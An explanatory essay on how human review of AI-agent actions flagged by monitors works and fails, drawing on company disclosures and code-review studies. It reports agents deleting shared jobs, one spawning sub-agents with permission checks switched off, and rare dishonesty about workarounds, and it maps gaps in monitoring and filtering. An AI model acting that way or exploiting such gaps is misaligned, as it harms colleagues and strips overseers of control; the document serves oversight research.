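# Human review of flagged AI agent actions and how it fails

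## How a flagged action reaches a human reviewer

In human review of AI agents, people check some of the actions that automated monitors flag as possibly harmful. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions, such as running a command, looking at the result, and editing a file. The companies that develop agents also use many of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Nobody can read everything that 30,000 agents do, so other AI models read much of it and people see a very small part.

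Human reviewers make a judgement that the companies do not yet leave to software alone, and they work under poor conditions. The code they review is often complex, and the records are long. A monitor has already flagged the action, but most alarms are false, and the agent may have finished by the time a reviewer decides. How much harm reviewers can prevent also depends on which actions reach them.

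### From command to remedy

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to free space on a shared server. The agent finds a directory of experiment results that nobody has opened for months and writes a command to delete it. The results belong to a colleague who needs them for a paper.

The delete command is the action. The trajectory is the full record of the run: the developer's instruction, the agent's reasoning where the company can see it, and every command with its output. (Anthropic's usual word for this is "transcript".)

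A monitor, usually a language model instructed to look for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, then reads the action. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompts the agent received. This matters in the server case because the developer's instruction is the best evidence of whether the agent had permission to touch other people's files.

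Neither monitor covers all of the company's traffic. Anthropic ran the output-only monitor on all output with extended reasoning from its most common agent set-ups, and on 5% of such output from elsewhere that showed signs of tool use. The monitor that also reads prompts covered 25% of actions from the common set-ups, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and everything the output-only monitor had flagged. Sampling 25% of actions reaches more than 25% of runs, because a run contains many actions. If actions are sampled independently, the chance of sampling at least one of ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Even if the delete command itself is not sampled, it will often reach the monitor in the conversation history of a later action that is.

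If a monitor reads the command, it returns a score or a severity level, and the company decides how high that must be for the action to be flagged. A flag means only that the action may be harmful.

An automatic filter discards most flags before a human sees them. Anthropic's filter removes common sources of false alarms and drops 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor flags. A model then summarises the remaining trajectories and sends the most worrying to human reviewers, about 30 summaries a week from this monitor.

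The remaining cases go into a queue for human reviewers. At Anthropic, the reviewers are researchers in AI control, which studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate some. The reviewer who reads the delete command has to work out whether the developer's instruction covered it, whether the agent checked who owned the directory, and whether the agent mentioned the deletion in its report.

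After a reviewer judges the deletion harmful, someone still has to restore the files. According to Anthropic, staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal messaging system and then weigh how much effort an investigation deserves. They may undo the consequences, search for similar actions and undo those too, patch the security settings or the monitors, and change how the company trains later models. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations catch misbehaviour or find effective fixes. Of these responses, only undoing the deletion would help the colleague with the missing results, and that depends on a backup.

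Anthropic's document also describes a real case similar to the invented one. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs, which are programs running on a shared cluster of computers. The monitoring flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline sent neither to a reviewer. Anthropic says this was probably because the filter focuses on the high-risk scenarios in the company's safety analysis, which don't include accidental deletions. The company says it would still have liked to see these cases, since the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted.

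### The user and the safety employee

The reviewer may be the agent's user, in this case the developer, or a safety employee. Before the delete command runs, the software around the agent can stop and show the developer a permission prompt asking whether to allow it. The safety employee reads the trajectories that remain after filtering, and may never have heard of the developer or the task.

The developer knows what the task was for and might recognise the directory, but also wants the disk cleared, sees one command at a time, and may have approved dozens of harmless ones that morning. The safety employee can read the whole run and has a reason to be suspicious of it, but must work out from the record what the developer meant.

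They usually work at different times, too. In synchronous review, such as a permission prompt, the action waits for the reviewer's decision. After-the-fact review happens once the action has already run. Anthropic's offline pipeline and the system OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 both work this way. SecurityBrief New Zealand, covering OpenAI's disclosure, noted that a faster monitor could eventually allow checks before an action runs.

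Users commonly review actions synchronously and employees after the fact, but there are exceptions. A developer who lets an agent work all night and reads the result in the morning is reviewing after the fact. Some arrangements combine the two kinds of review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier for the company's test environments that looks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the action is already blocked, a slow decision by that person wastes some working time, whereas in ordinary after-the-fact review it could lead to the loss of files.

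Timing matters most when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic calls after-the-fact monitoring an unsuitable mitigation for unrecoverable actions and relies instead on measures that block them beforehand.

Sometimes neither the user nor the safety staff gets a chance to review an action. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts an incident from Anthropic's report of the same name. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The user had received no prompt and the safety staff had received no flag, so the company learned of the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot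 confirm this because there is no monitoring record of the trajectory for a reviewer to read afterward.

### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

Monitors and reviewers can both make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that one of them judges acceptable, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that are missed. A false alarm is a harmless action that a monitor flags or a reviewer judges harmful. Changing the monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the monitor flags every deletion, it will catch the deletion of the colleague's results, but it will also flag every routine clean-up of temporary files.

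How bad that trade is depends on prevalence, the share of cases a monitor or reviewer sees that are harmful. Prevalence appears to be very low for agents inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was dishonest about working around an obstacle, or tried to make such an action harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (stretches of model output), or fewer than one in 500,000. The estimate comes from the company's own automated pipeline, so it leaves out any cases the pipeline missed. It also covers only one narrow kind of misbehaviour.

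At such a prevalence, even a monitor that is good by most standards produces flags that are nearly all false. Suppose that 20 of 10 million actions are harmful, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate, and that the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The 90% is invented, but the 1% is close to the share of internal traffic flagged by a later version of Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor. The monitor produces 18 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 5,600 is real. A person who read 50 flags at random every week would expect to wait about two years for a harmful one.

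Anthropic searched its own past records as part of its account of cybersecurity incidents during evaluations. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million to a Claude model for review, more than any team of people could have read. The search found again the four incidents the company already knew about, or one per 2.3 million escalated transcripts. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem of false alarms, because one incident can involve many transcripts and the initial scan looked for web addresses, which are not harmful in themselves.

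Because harmful actions are rare, an automated filter selects which trajectories reviewers see. It is meant to raise the prevalence of harmful cases in the queue, so that a person who opens a trajectory has a reasonable chance of finding one. But the filter also adds another point at which harmful cases can be missed. When it discards one, the company treats the case as acceptable even though nobody has decided that it is.

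### How much reaches a person

OpenAI's disclosure covered about five months of monitoring and tens of millions of internal coding trajectories. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to members of two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate internal testing, so reviewers saw more bad behaviour than the agents produced in ordinary work.

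OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because employees tend to report what they notice, and behaviour that a busy user notices is probably among the easier kinds to catch.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. They take these numbers from two company publications, a post on measuring the pace of AI development and the August 2026 Risk Report. The company's April document also gives the figure of 50. If the false-alarm filter still dropped 95% of flags, as it did for one monitor in April, 5,000 of the 100,000 would remain and people would read one in 100 of those. On that assumption, the ranking by automated summary reduces the number of cases by a factor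 of 100, compared with 20 for the filter.

Neither company has published the share of all agent activity that people read, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from other figures. For OpenAI, they estimate 0.001–0.01% of trajectories, which is 1,000 cases out of "tens of millions" if that phrase means 10 to 100 million. For Anthropic, they use the company's statement that its monitoring flags one to two transcripts per thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and the 50 that people read would be 0.00005–0.0001% of the total, or one in one to two million. Anthropic does not report the total, and the estimate covers only its most-used internal platform. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues give a more cautious figure of "less than 0.01%" for both companies.

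The weekly loads are closer than these percentages suggest. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, compared with Anthropic's 50. The similarity may be a coincidence, since OpenAI counts alerts sent for review and Anthropic counts trajectories read. But Anthropic gave the same figure in April and in August, which looks more like a fixed reading budget than a count of alarming cases. If so, a bad week leaves more cases unread, whereas at a company that sends reviewers everything above a fixed severity, it makes the queue longer.

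Review can work well even when people read only a tiny share of cases. If the filter reliably puts the worst 50 at the top, reading 5,000 would add little. But the smaller the share, the more review depends on the filter, so it matters how often each step passes on the cases it should.

### The chain of four probabilities

For a harmful action to end well by this route, a monitor must flag it, the filter must select the flag for a person, the person must judge the action harmful, and somebody must then stop it or undo it before the damage is final. Each step operates only on what the previous one let through, so the probabilities multiply:

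P(harm stopped) = P(flagged) × P(selected for a person, given flagged) × P(judged harmful, given selected) × P(stopped in time, given judged harmful)

If four steps must all work to stop a harmful action, and their success rates are 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% (invented numbers), the chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%. About three in four harmful actions get through, even though each step works at least half the time.

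The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Improving the monitor from 0.9 to 1 would raise the product only from 0.25 to 0.28. If the company instead stopped every action that a reviewer judged harmful, the product would double to 0.50. Research on monitors can therefore yield little protection while a later step stays weak.

One weak step can make the whole pipeline ineffective. If Anthropic's reviewers picked their one flag in 2,000 at random, the selection factor would be 0.0005, and with the other invented numbers unchanged, the pipeline would stop about one harmful action in 6,300. The filter therefore has to do far better than chance, and there is a little evidence that it does. Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which people had staged misbehaviour, among a day of real traffic, and the filter surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the 95% confidence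 interval for the share of such transcripts it surfaces runs from 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not repeat the test for the filter behind its output-only monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how this affects the number of harmful cases they keep.

Review of the two deletions of cluster jobs failed at different points in this chain. When Mythos Preview deleted the jobs, the action was flagged but not selected for review. In the other case, the agents ran outside monitoring, so the deletion could not be flagged and the later steps could not help. With a permission prompt, the user sees every request and the action waits for an answer, so selection and timely review are close to certain, and success depends almost entirely on whether the user recognises a bad command.

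Multiplying the probabilities for each step is exact only if each one is measured on cases that passed the earlier steps. Testing reviewers on a random set of harmful actions would give the wrong probability for the review step, because real reviewers see only actions that a monitor flagged and a filter let through, and these may be easier to recognise as harmful. Averages across kinds of harm can also mislead. A pipeline may catch most deletions of files that have a backup but few deletions of files that have none, and its average catch rate would still look good.

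The formula also leaves out other ways to find a harmful action. Anthropic says that staff come across mistakes when they work on related code or check research results, and that its cyber defence systems watch for intrusions. It also argues that a model which misbehaves deliberately would probably do so more than once, and that one discovery would help staff find the rest. In the invented example, the chance that a person sees a harmful action and recognises it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. Over three such actions, the chance of recognising at least one rises to 88% if the three chances are independent. They often are not, because a filter that discards one clumsy deletion is likely to discard the next for the same reason. Repeated chances to catch the model also do not help when a single action does the irreversible damage.

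Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report two measures that together cover the whole chain. The first is the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both monitors and people, which reflects every step up to the human verdict. The second is the time from an agent's action to the remedy, which determines whether the verdict comes in time to be useful. With the invented numbers, half of the planted flaws would get past everyone, and half of those a reviewer recognised would already have done their damage.

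## Judging code the reviewer did not write

Once a harmful code change has passed the monitor and the filter, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer recognises it as harmful. The best evidence on how often people do so comes from software engineering studies in which researchers plant faults in code and count how many reviewers find them. Developers usually review code as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that shows which lines the author added and removed. A colleague can comment on it or approve it before anyone merges it.

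### One changed line

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove hard-coded numbers from a program that deletes old temporary files every night. The agent changes one line:

```
-  max_age_days = 30
+  max_age_days = settings[project]["retention_days"]

   for file in project_files:
       if age_in_days(file) > max_age_days:
           delete(file)
```

The setting is 30 for most projects, so nothing changes. It is 0 for archived projects, and a comment in another file explains that 0 means "keep for ever". The clean-up program does not implement that convention, so it compares each file's age with 0 and deletes the whole archive.

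A monitor flags the change because it affects which files the program deletes. The reviewer first works out what the change is for, then needs to find out what the program will now do. The agent's description, "read the retention period from the project settings", covers only what the agent set out to do, but the reviewer may be tempted to stop there because it is accurate and matches the request.

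The reviewer has to follow the new value from its source to the lines it controls. Data flow is the path a value takes through a program, and control flow is the order in which lines run and the conditions under which they run. Here the code reads a number from the settings and uses it in a comparison that determines whether a deletion happens. The pull request shows the comparison and the deletion but not the numbers, so the reviewer has to open the settings file and read past the first few entries, which are all set to 30.

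Even a reviewer who reaches the 0 may take it to mean "delete at once", a sensible policy for temporary files. Only someone who knows the convention, or who searches for other code that uses the setting, will see the problem. A safety employee from another part of the company probably won't know the convention, though a colleague of the developer might.

The reviewer must then decide what kind of fault this is. The agent may have made a mistake because it never saw the comment, read the comment and left out the special case as a shortcut, or meant to destroy the archive. The changed line is identical in all three cases, so the reviewer has to look for evidence in the trajectory, such as whether the agent opened the file with the comment. Trajectories can be very long. The company needs to know which it was because a mistake calls for a repair, while deliberate destruction calls for a search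 through everything else the agent did.

### What people find when researchers plant the faults

In an experiment published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so their higher counts may partly reflect a greater willingness to flag code rather than greater skill.

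In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 participants, most of them working software developers, review a code change without telling them that the study was about security. The change was about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. For 80 participants, it contained an SQL injection flaw. The program pasted a user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in commands of their own. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

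Both flaws exist because the program trusts whatever the user types, yet 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. Textbooks cover SQL injection, and many participants said they recognised it on sight. To find the unchecked quantity, a reviewer has to think of a particular value and work out what the program would do with it. Catching the 0 in the clean-up program requires the same kind of thinking.

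The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity. So 45 of the 66 people (68%) whose code had the unchecked quantity never found it, even after being told that those 140 lines contained a vulnerability.

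This second reading is the closest of these experiments to the review of a flagged action, because the reviewer of a flagged action has also been warned that something may be wrong. Real flags should help less than the warning in the experiment, which was always true. Nearly all flags on agents are false alarms, and a reviewer who knows this has less reason to keep looking. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check participants' effort, and in eight answers, people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer of agent code could likewise decide that a harmless oddity explains the flag and end the review.

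A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether an instruction to look for security faults would help reviewers find them. The 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log in readable form, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Participants were told to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests.

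| What reviewers received | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Instruction to look for security faults | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Instruction and a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The instruction raised detection from 3% to 46% for the logged password and from 21% to 61% for MD5. Braz and colleagues describe the instruction, with or without a checklist, as making detection eight times more likely. That figure is a ratio of odds (people who found a flaw against people who missed it), not an eightfold rise in the share who found it. The checklists made no significant further difference, even the short one with only items relevant to the change.

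The gain is large for an instruction that takes almost no effort to give, and it suggests that many reviewers had the necessary knowledge and weren't using it. Other evidence supports this. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), only about 1% of review comments concern security. In interviews and a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), most developers did not at first mention security as something they focus on. The instructed groups are the better comparison for a safety employee reading flagged changes, who is always looking for harm, but more than half of the reviewers in those groups still missed the logged password.

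These rates may still be too favourable. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, only 165 finished it, and they were probably more willing than most to read carefully. Participants could also see all the code they needed on the screen, yet one who missed the MD5 flaw explained, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software." In the clean-up case, the reviewer would instead have to suspect that another part of the software makes a harmless-looking line dangerous.

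### Expertise, reading speed and size

Reviewers with more years of experience are not reliably better at finding flaws. In the 2021 experiment, years of experience made no significant difference, but people did better if they had reviewed code more often in the past year or thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own. The 2013 experiment also found that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. However, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites work by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review process hardly mattered.

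These findings are compatible if the relevant expertise is knowledge of the particular kind of fault. The only uninstructed participant who found the logged password in the 2022 experiment worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. While preparing that experiment, the researchers showed the code to two security engineers, one with five years of experience and one with two, and both found both flaws. Two engineers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a company choosing reviewers should probably ask what faults they have seen before, including, for agent code, faults specific to the system the agent was changing.

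Inspectors also tend to find fewer errors when they read faster, though the data are old. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects results from formal code inspections, in which a team prepares and then goes through the code together. In data from Basili and Perricone, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when working at 50 lines an hour and in 0.6% at 200 lines an hour. Russell measured 3.7% at 150 lines an hour and 0.8% at 750. Inspectors may have gone faster through code with fewer errors, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

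The 2022 experiment hints at which faults reviewers miss when they rush. Participants who spent longer were significantly more likely to find the logged password, but not significantly more likely to find the use of MD5. MD5 is named in the code, so a reviewer who knows it is insecure can spot it at a glance. Finding the logged password requires working out what the program writes to the log when a database command fails.

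Reviewers also do worse on large changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a study by Baum and colleagues that found review more effective for smaller changes. It also cites Google's advice that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too many. By Google's standard, the changes in both Braz experiments were moderate in size, but most uninstructed reviewers still missed three of the four vulnerabilities.

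### When an AI system wrote the code

Recent studies show much more about how people behave when they review AI-written code than about what they catch. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, although people had written all of them. Participants' eyes rested up to 60% longer on labelled code when the code was complex. The jumps between resting points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same length.

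The experiment by Khojah and colleagues does not establish that reviewers are more careful with AI code. They planted faults only to make the task realistic and did not count how many the participants found. They also removed calls to other files, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have looked beyond the code provided. One result useful for agent review is that 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of it. A reviewer of the clean-up change could use the developer's request in the same way, though it would not reveal the convention about 0.

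*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests and said they gave weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, but the checks they described were much the same as for human work. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI code, some of which contained deliberately inserted bugs. The students received feedback along with those bugs, so the sessions are better evidence of how people repair a known fault than of whether they would have noticed it.

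*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. When people took part, they were often instructing an agent rather than assessing the code, so it is risky to count comments as evidence of oversight. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could come from closer scrutiny, worse code or repeated instructions to an agent.

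*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI developers' open repositories. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use were formally reviewed by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies may review their internal code more or less strictly than the code in these public repositories.

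### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company as AI output grew. It uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

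Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The absolute amount of human work rose even though people commented on a smaller share of pull requests. If the earlier shares apply to the early-2025 baseline, then for every 100 pull requests at that time, people commented on 39 and left 11 unreviewed. Later there were 310, of which people commented on about 65 and left about 99 unreviewed, a ninefold increase in unreviewed pull requests.

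Reading every change carefully would have taken far more time than before. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Inspection guides recommend a range of reading speeds that includes 150 lines an hour. At that speed, a developer who reviewed as many pull requests as they wrote, all of median size, would have needed about 5 hours a month in early 2025 and 18 hours in April 2026. The true figures would be higher because a few very large pull requests raise the average above the median.

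Despite all this, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they also report that it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that revert (undo) an already merged change declined slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

This doesn't show that review was working as well as before, because someone reverts a change only after noticing that it did damage. In the clean-up case, the company might discover the empty archive months later, when a person needed an old file, and then repair the program with a new change instead of a revert. Such repairs may appear in the records as bug fixes. At the usage level of April 2026, AI use had raised bug-fix pull requests per developer by a factor of 2.6 and all pull requests by a factor of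 1.8. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found no tendency for authors to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging AI-written code, but they checked only fixes by the same author in the same repository.

The revert rate is also a share of a fast-growing total, and it fell even though reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. Nor does the rate show whether human review was good or had never caught much. If reviewers seldom stopped the sort of defect that leads to a revert, the company could lose much of their attention with little effect on reverts. Automated review may equally have caught what people no longer did.

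The revert rate is nearly useless for measuring rare harm. Suppose that developers revert 2% of changes and that one change in 10,000 is harmful. If reviewers went from catching every harmful change to catching none, and developers later found and reverted them all, the revert rate would rise from 2% to 2.01%, an increase too small to notice in a chart. The merge rate is even worse evidence, because lenient reviewers let more changes through.

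### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads code and writes comments on possible faults for the human reviewer. OpenAI's CriticGPT was a well-known early example from 2024. Critics are now routine at companies like the one He and colleagues studied, where review bots wrote about half of all comments. They could help most with the part of the task that people find tedious. In the clean-up case, a critic with access to the whole repository could look up every use of the retention setting in seconds and might find the comment about 0.

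How much automated review comments help depends on what people do with them. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They asked each developer to review one program alone, another starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a supposedly automated review that listed every planted problem. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both when they worked alone and when they started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already listed 42% of the problems on average, so developers who started from its review added little of their own, and they commented mainly on the places it had pointed to. They also saved no time, because they had to check each claim against the code.

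GPT-4 is several generations old, so its detection rate is not evidence about current models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that, in tests of newer models, Claude found all five textbook bugs in five short functions on every run, including an incorrect leap-year rule. When the bug broke a professional convention that the code did not state, such as how to divide an insurance premium over part of a year, detection by four models ranged from 0% to 100%. Each test used only five functions, so these are demonstrations more than measurements. But the pattern makes sense, since a better model can't recover a rule that nobody wrote down. The convention about 0 is written down, so a critic could find it if the company provided the file.

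Critics also make claims that waste the reviewer's time. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the improvements the human reviewers had suggested and raised many other issues, of which about 40% were meaningful. Even correct comments can be about minor problems. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, two developers graded the severity of problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the additional ones GPT-4 reported averaged 1.6.

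This may be acceptable for ordinary development. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred to begin with an AI-written review, though the preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A long list of minor points is a bigger problem for a safety reviewer, because the one comment about the archive may be somewhere in the middle. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own. That keeps the reviewer's search independent and limits deference to the machine, but the AI review then can't shorten the first reading.

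### Whether tests and small changes are enough

Some engineers doubt that people need to understand all this code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep faults of logic, and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If human review catches so little, a company might be just as safe making small changes that are easy to undo and running automated tests, which check a program's results against the expected ones.

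Tests catch many faults, and fatigue doesn't affect them. But they cover only cases that someone thought of. For example, a test of the clean-up program with a 30-day setting would pass both before and after the agent's change. If the agent also writes the tests, they are likely to repeat any misunderstanding in its code. Participants in the 2022 experiment were told to assume that all tests passed, and both vulnerabilities could be present in code that passed them. Tests may even draw attention away from the code. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a change was labelled as machine-written.

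Human reading can also find many more defects than the Microsoft study suggests. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* describes an IBM system in which inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, found 8. Inspectors who read the code before the tests ran would have found the easy defects first, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of inspection. These were also formal inspections, which take much more time than reviewing a modern pull request.

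The evidence for keeping changes small is mixed. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment with 28 developers, found that splitting a large change into smaller coherent ones reduced the number of issues they wrongly reported. It did not increase the number of defects they found or improve their understanding of why the author had made the change. Fewer false alarms would help a safety reviewer, but the clean-up change is a single line and can't be split. Splitting can also separate a dangerous line from the one that makes it dangerous. For example, one pull request could set archived projects to 0, and another, a week later, could make the clean-up program read the setting.

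The objection is right about harms that people can name in advance. If a developer writes a test that fails whenever the clean-up program deletes a file from an archived project, the test catches this fault and no reviewer has to notice the 0. Someone who understands the system still has to think of the rule, but they can do it once, without the pressure of reviewing dozens of changes a week. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide beforehand which changes may go through without human review, and written rules of this kind would make that decision safer. A test can't show whether the agent knew what it was doing, because the program deletes the same files either way.

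## Reading long agent records, in full and in summary

To find out what an agent knew when it acted, a reviewer has to read the trajectory rather than the code. It may show that the agent opened a file containing a warning, or that the user had ruled out what the agent then did. But a trajectory is usually much longer than a code change, and most of it can be tool output. Few reviewers have time to read all of one, so they often start from a summary written by a model. What they can catch then depends on what the summary includes.

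### Evidence spread over a run

Suppose the developer who wanted space on the shared server began by writing, "Free up 200 GB. You can delete old results from our project." Sixty steps later, the agent deletes a directory called `runs_0417`. The command looks harmless because the developer allowed the agent to delete old results.

To judge the deletion, the reviewer has to go back to the developer's message and notice that the permission covers only one project. They also have to find a directory listing, perhaps forty steps earlier, whose owner column shows that `runs_0417` belongs to a user called `mkovacs`. The trajectory doesn't show whether `mkovacs` works on the developer's project, so the reviewer has to check a staff list or ask somebody.

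Permission can also lapse while an agent is working, because an approval expires or an action's recipient changes. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) built *BLINDSPOT*, a set of simulated tasks that test whether agents act safely over many turns. They judge each action by the rules and approvals in force when the agent takes it.

In one example, a user makes a legitimate request for an office assistant to summarise an internal sales report. The user may then request individual customers' records, mention that a manager has already approved, and ask the assistant to send the data outside the company. Employees often make requests like these for good reasons. A reviewer who sees only the last email can't tell that the task began as an internal summary. Even the full conversation may contain only the user's word that a manager agreed. The simulated runs averaged 14.7 turns, and some agents acted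 safely for several turns before doing something unsafe.

An action can also be wrong because the agent relied on an earlier mistake. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues study deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report. They count actions that look reasonable in context but depend on something the agent had made up. On tasks chosen because they provoke errors, their automated evaluation put only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions in this category, depending on the system. But a reviewer who checks only whether each action follows from the previous step would probably accept all of these actions.

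### The effort of reading everything

Zhan and colleagues also had two annotators independently check the same 20 trajectories by hand. Both had master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking. Each trajectory had about 155 actions and 286 factual claims, or about 8,800 units across all 20. They reported that one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 10 to 20 seconds a unit. At that rate, a single trajectory takes 1.2 to 2.5 hours.

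A reviewer can compare a claim with a passage already on the screen in ten or twenty seconds, but can seldom find the passage in that time. The annotators had read each trajectory in full, including its web pages, before they started on the units. If the estimate leaves out that first reading, the whole job took longer than estimated.

The annotators' agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

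κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters when most units are correct. If each annotator marked a random 90% of units as correct, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 97% of the 8,800 units and disagreed on about 270.

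So two trained people can apply the same criteria to a long record and mostly reach the same answers. Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so they may still have overlooked the same things. The annotators also judged narrow questions, such as whether an action matched the user's query. Reviewers have more room to disagree about whether the developer's message covered `runs_0417`.

Search agents produce records of a similar kind. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected 1,243 failed runs, which averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one.) An approximate conversion gives the reading time:

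65,100 tokens × 0.75 words per token ≈ 48,800 words

48,800 words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours

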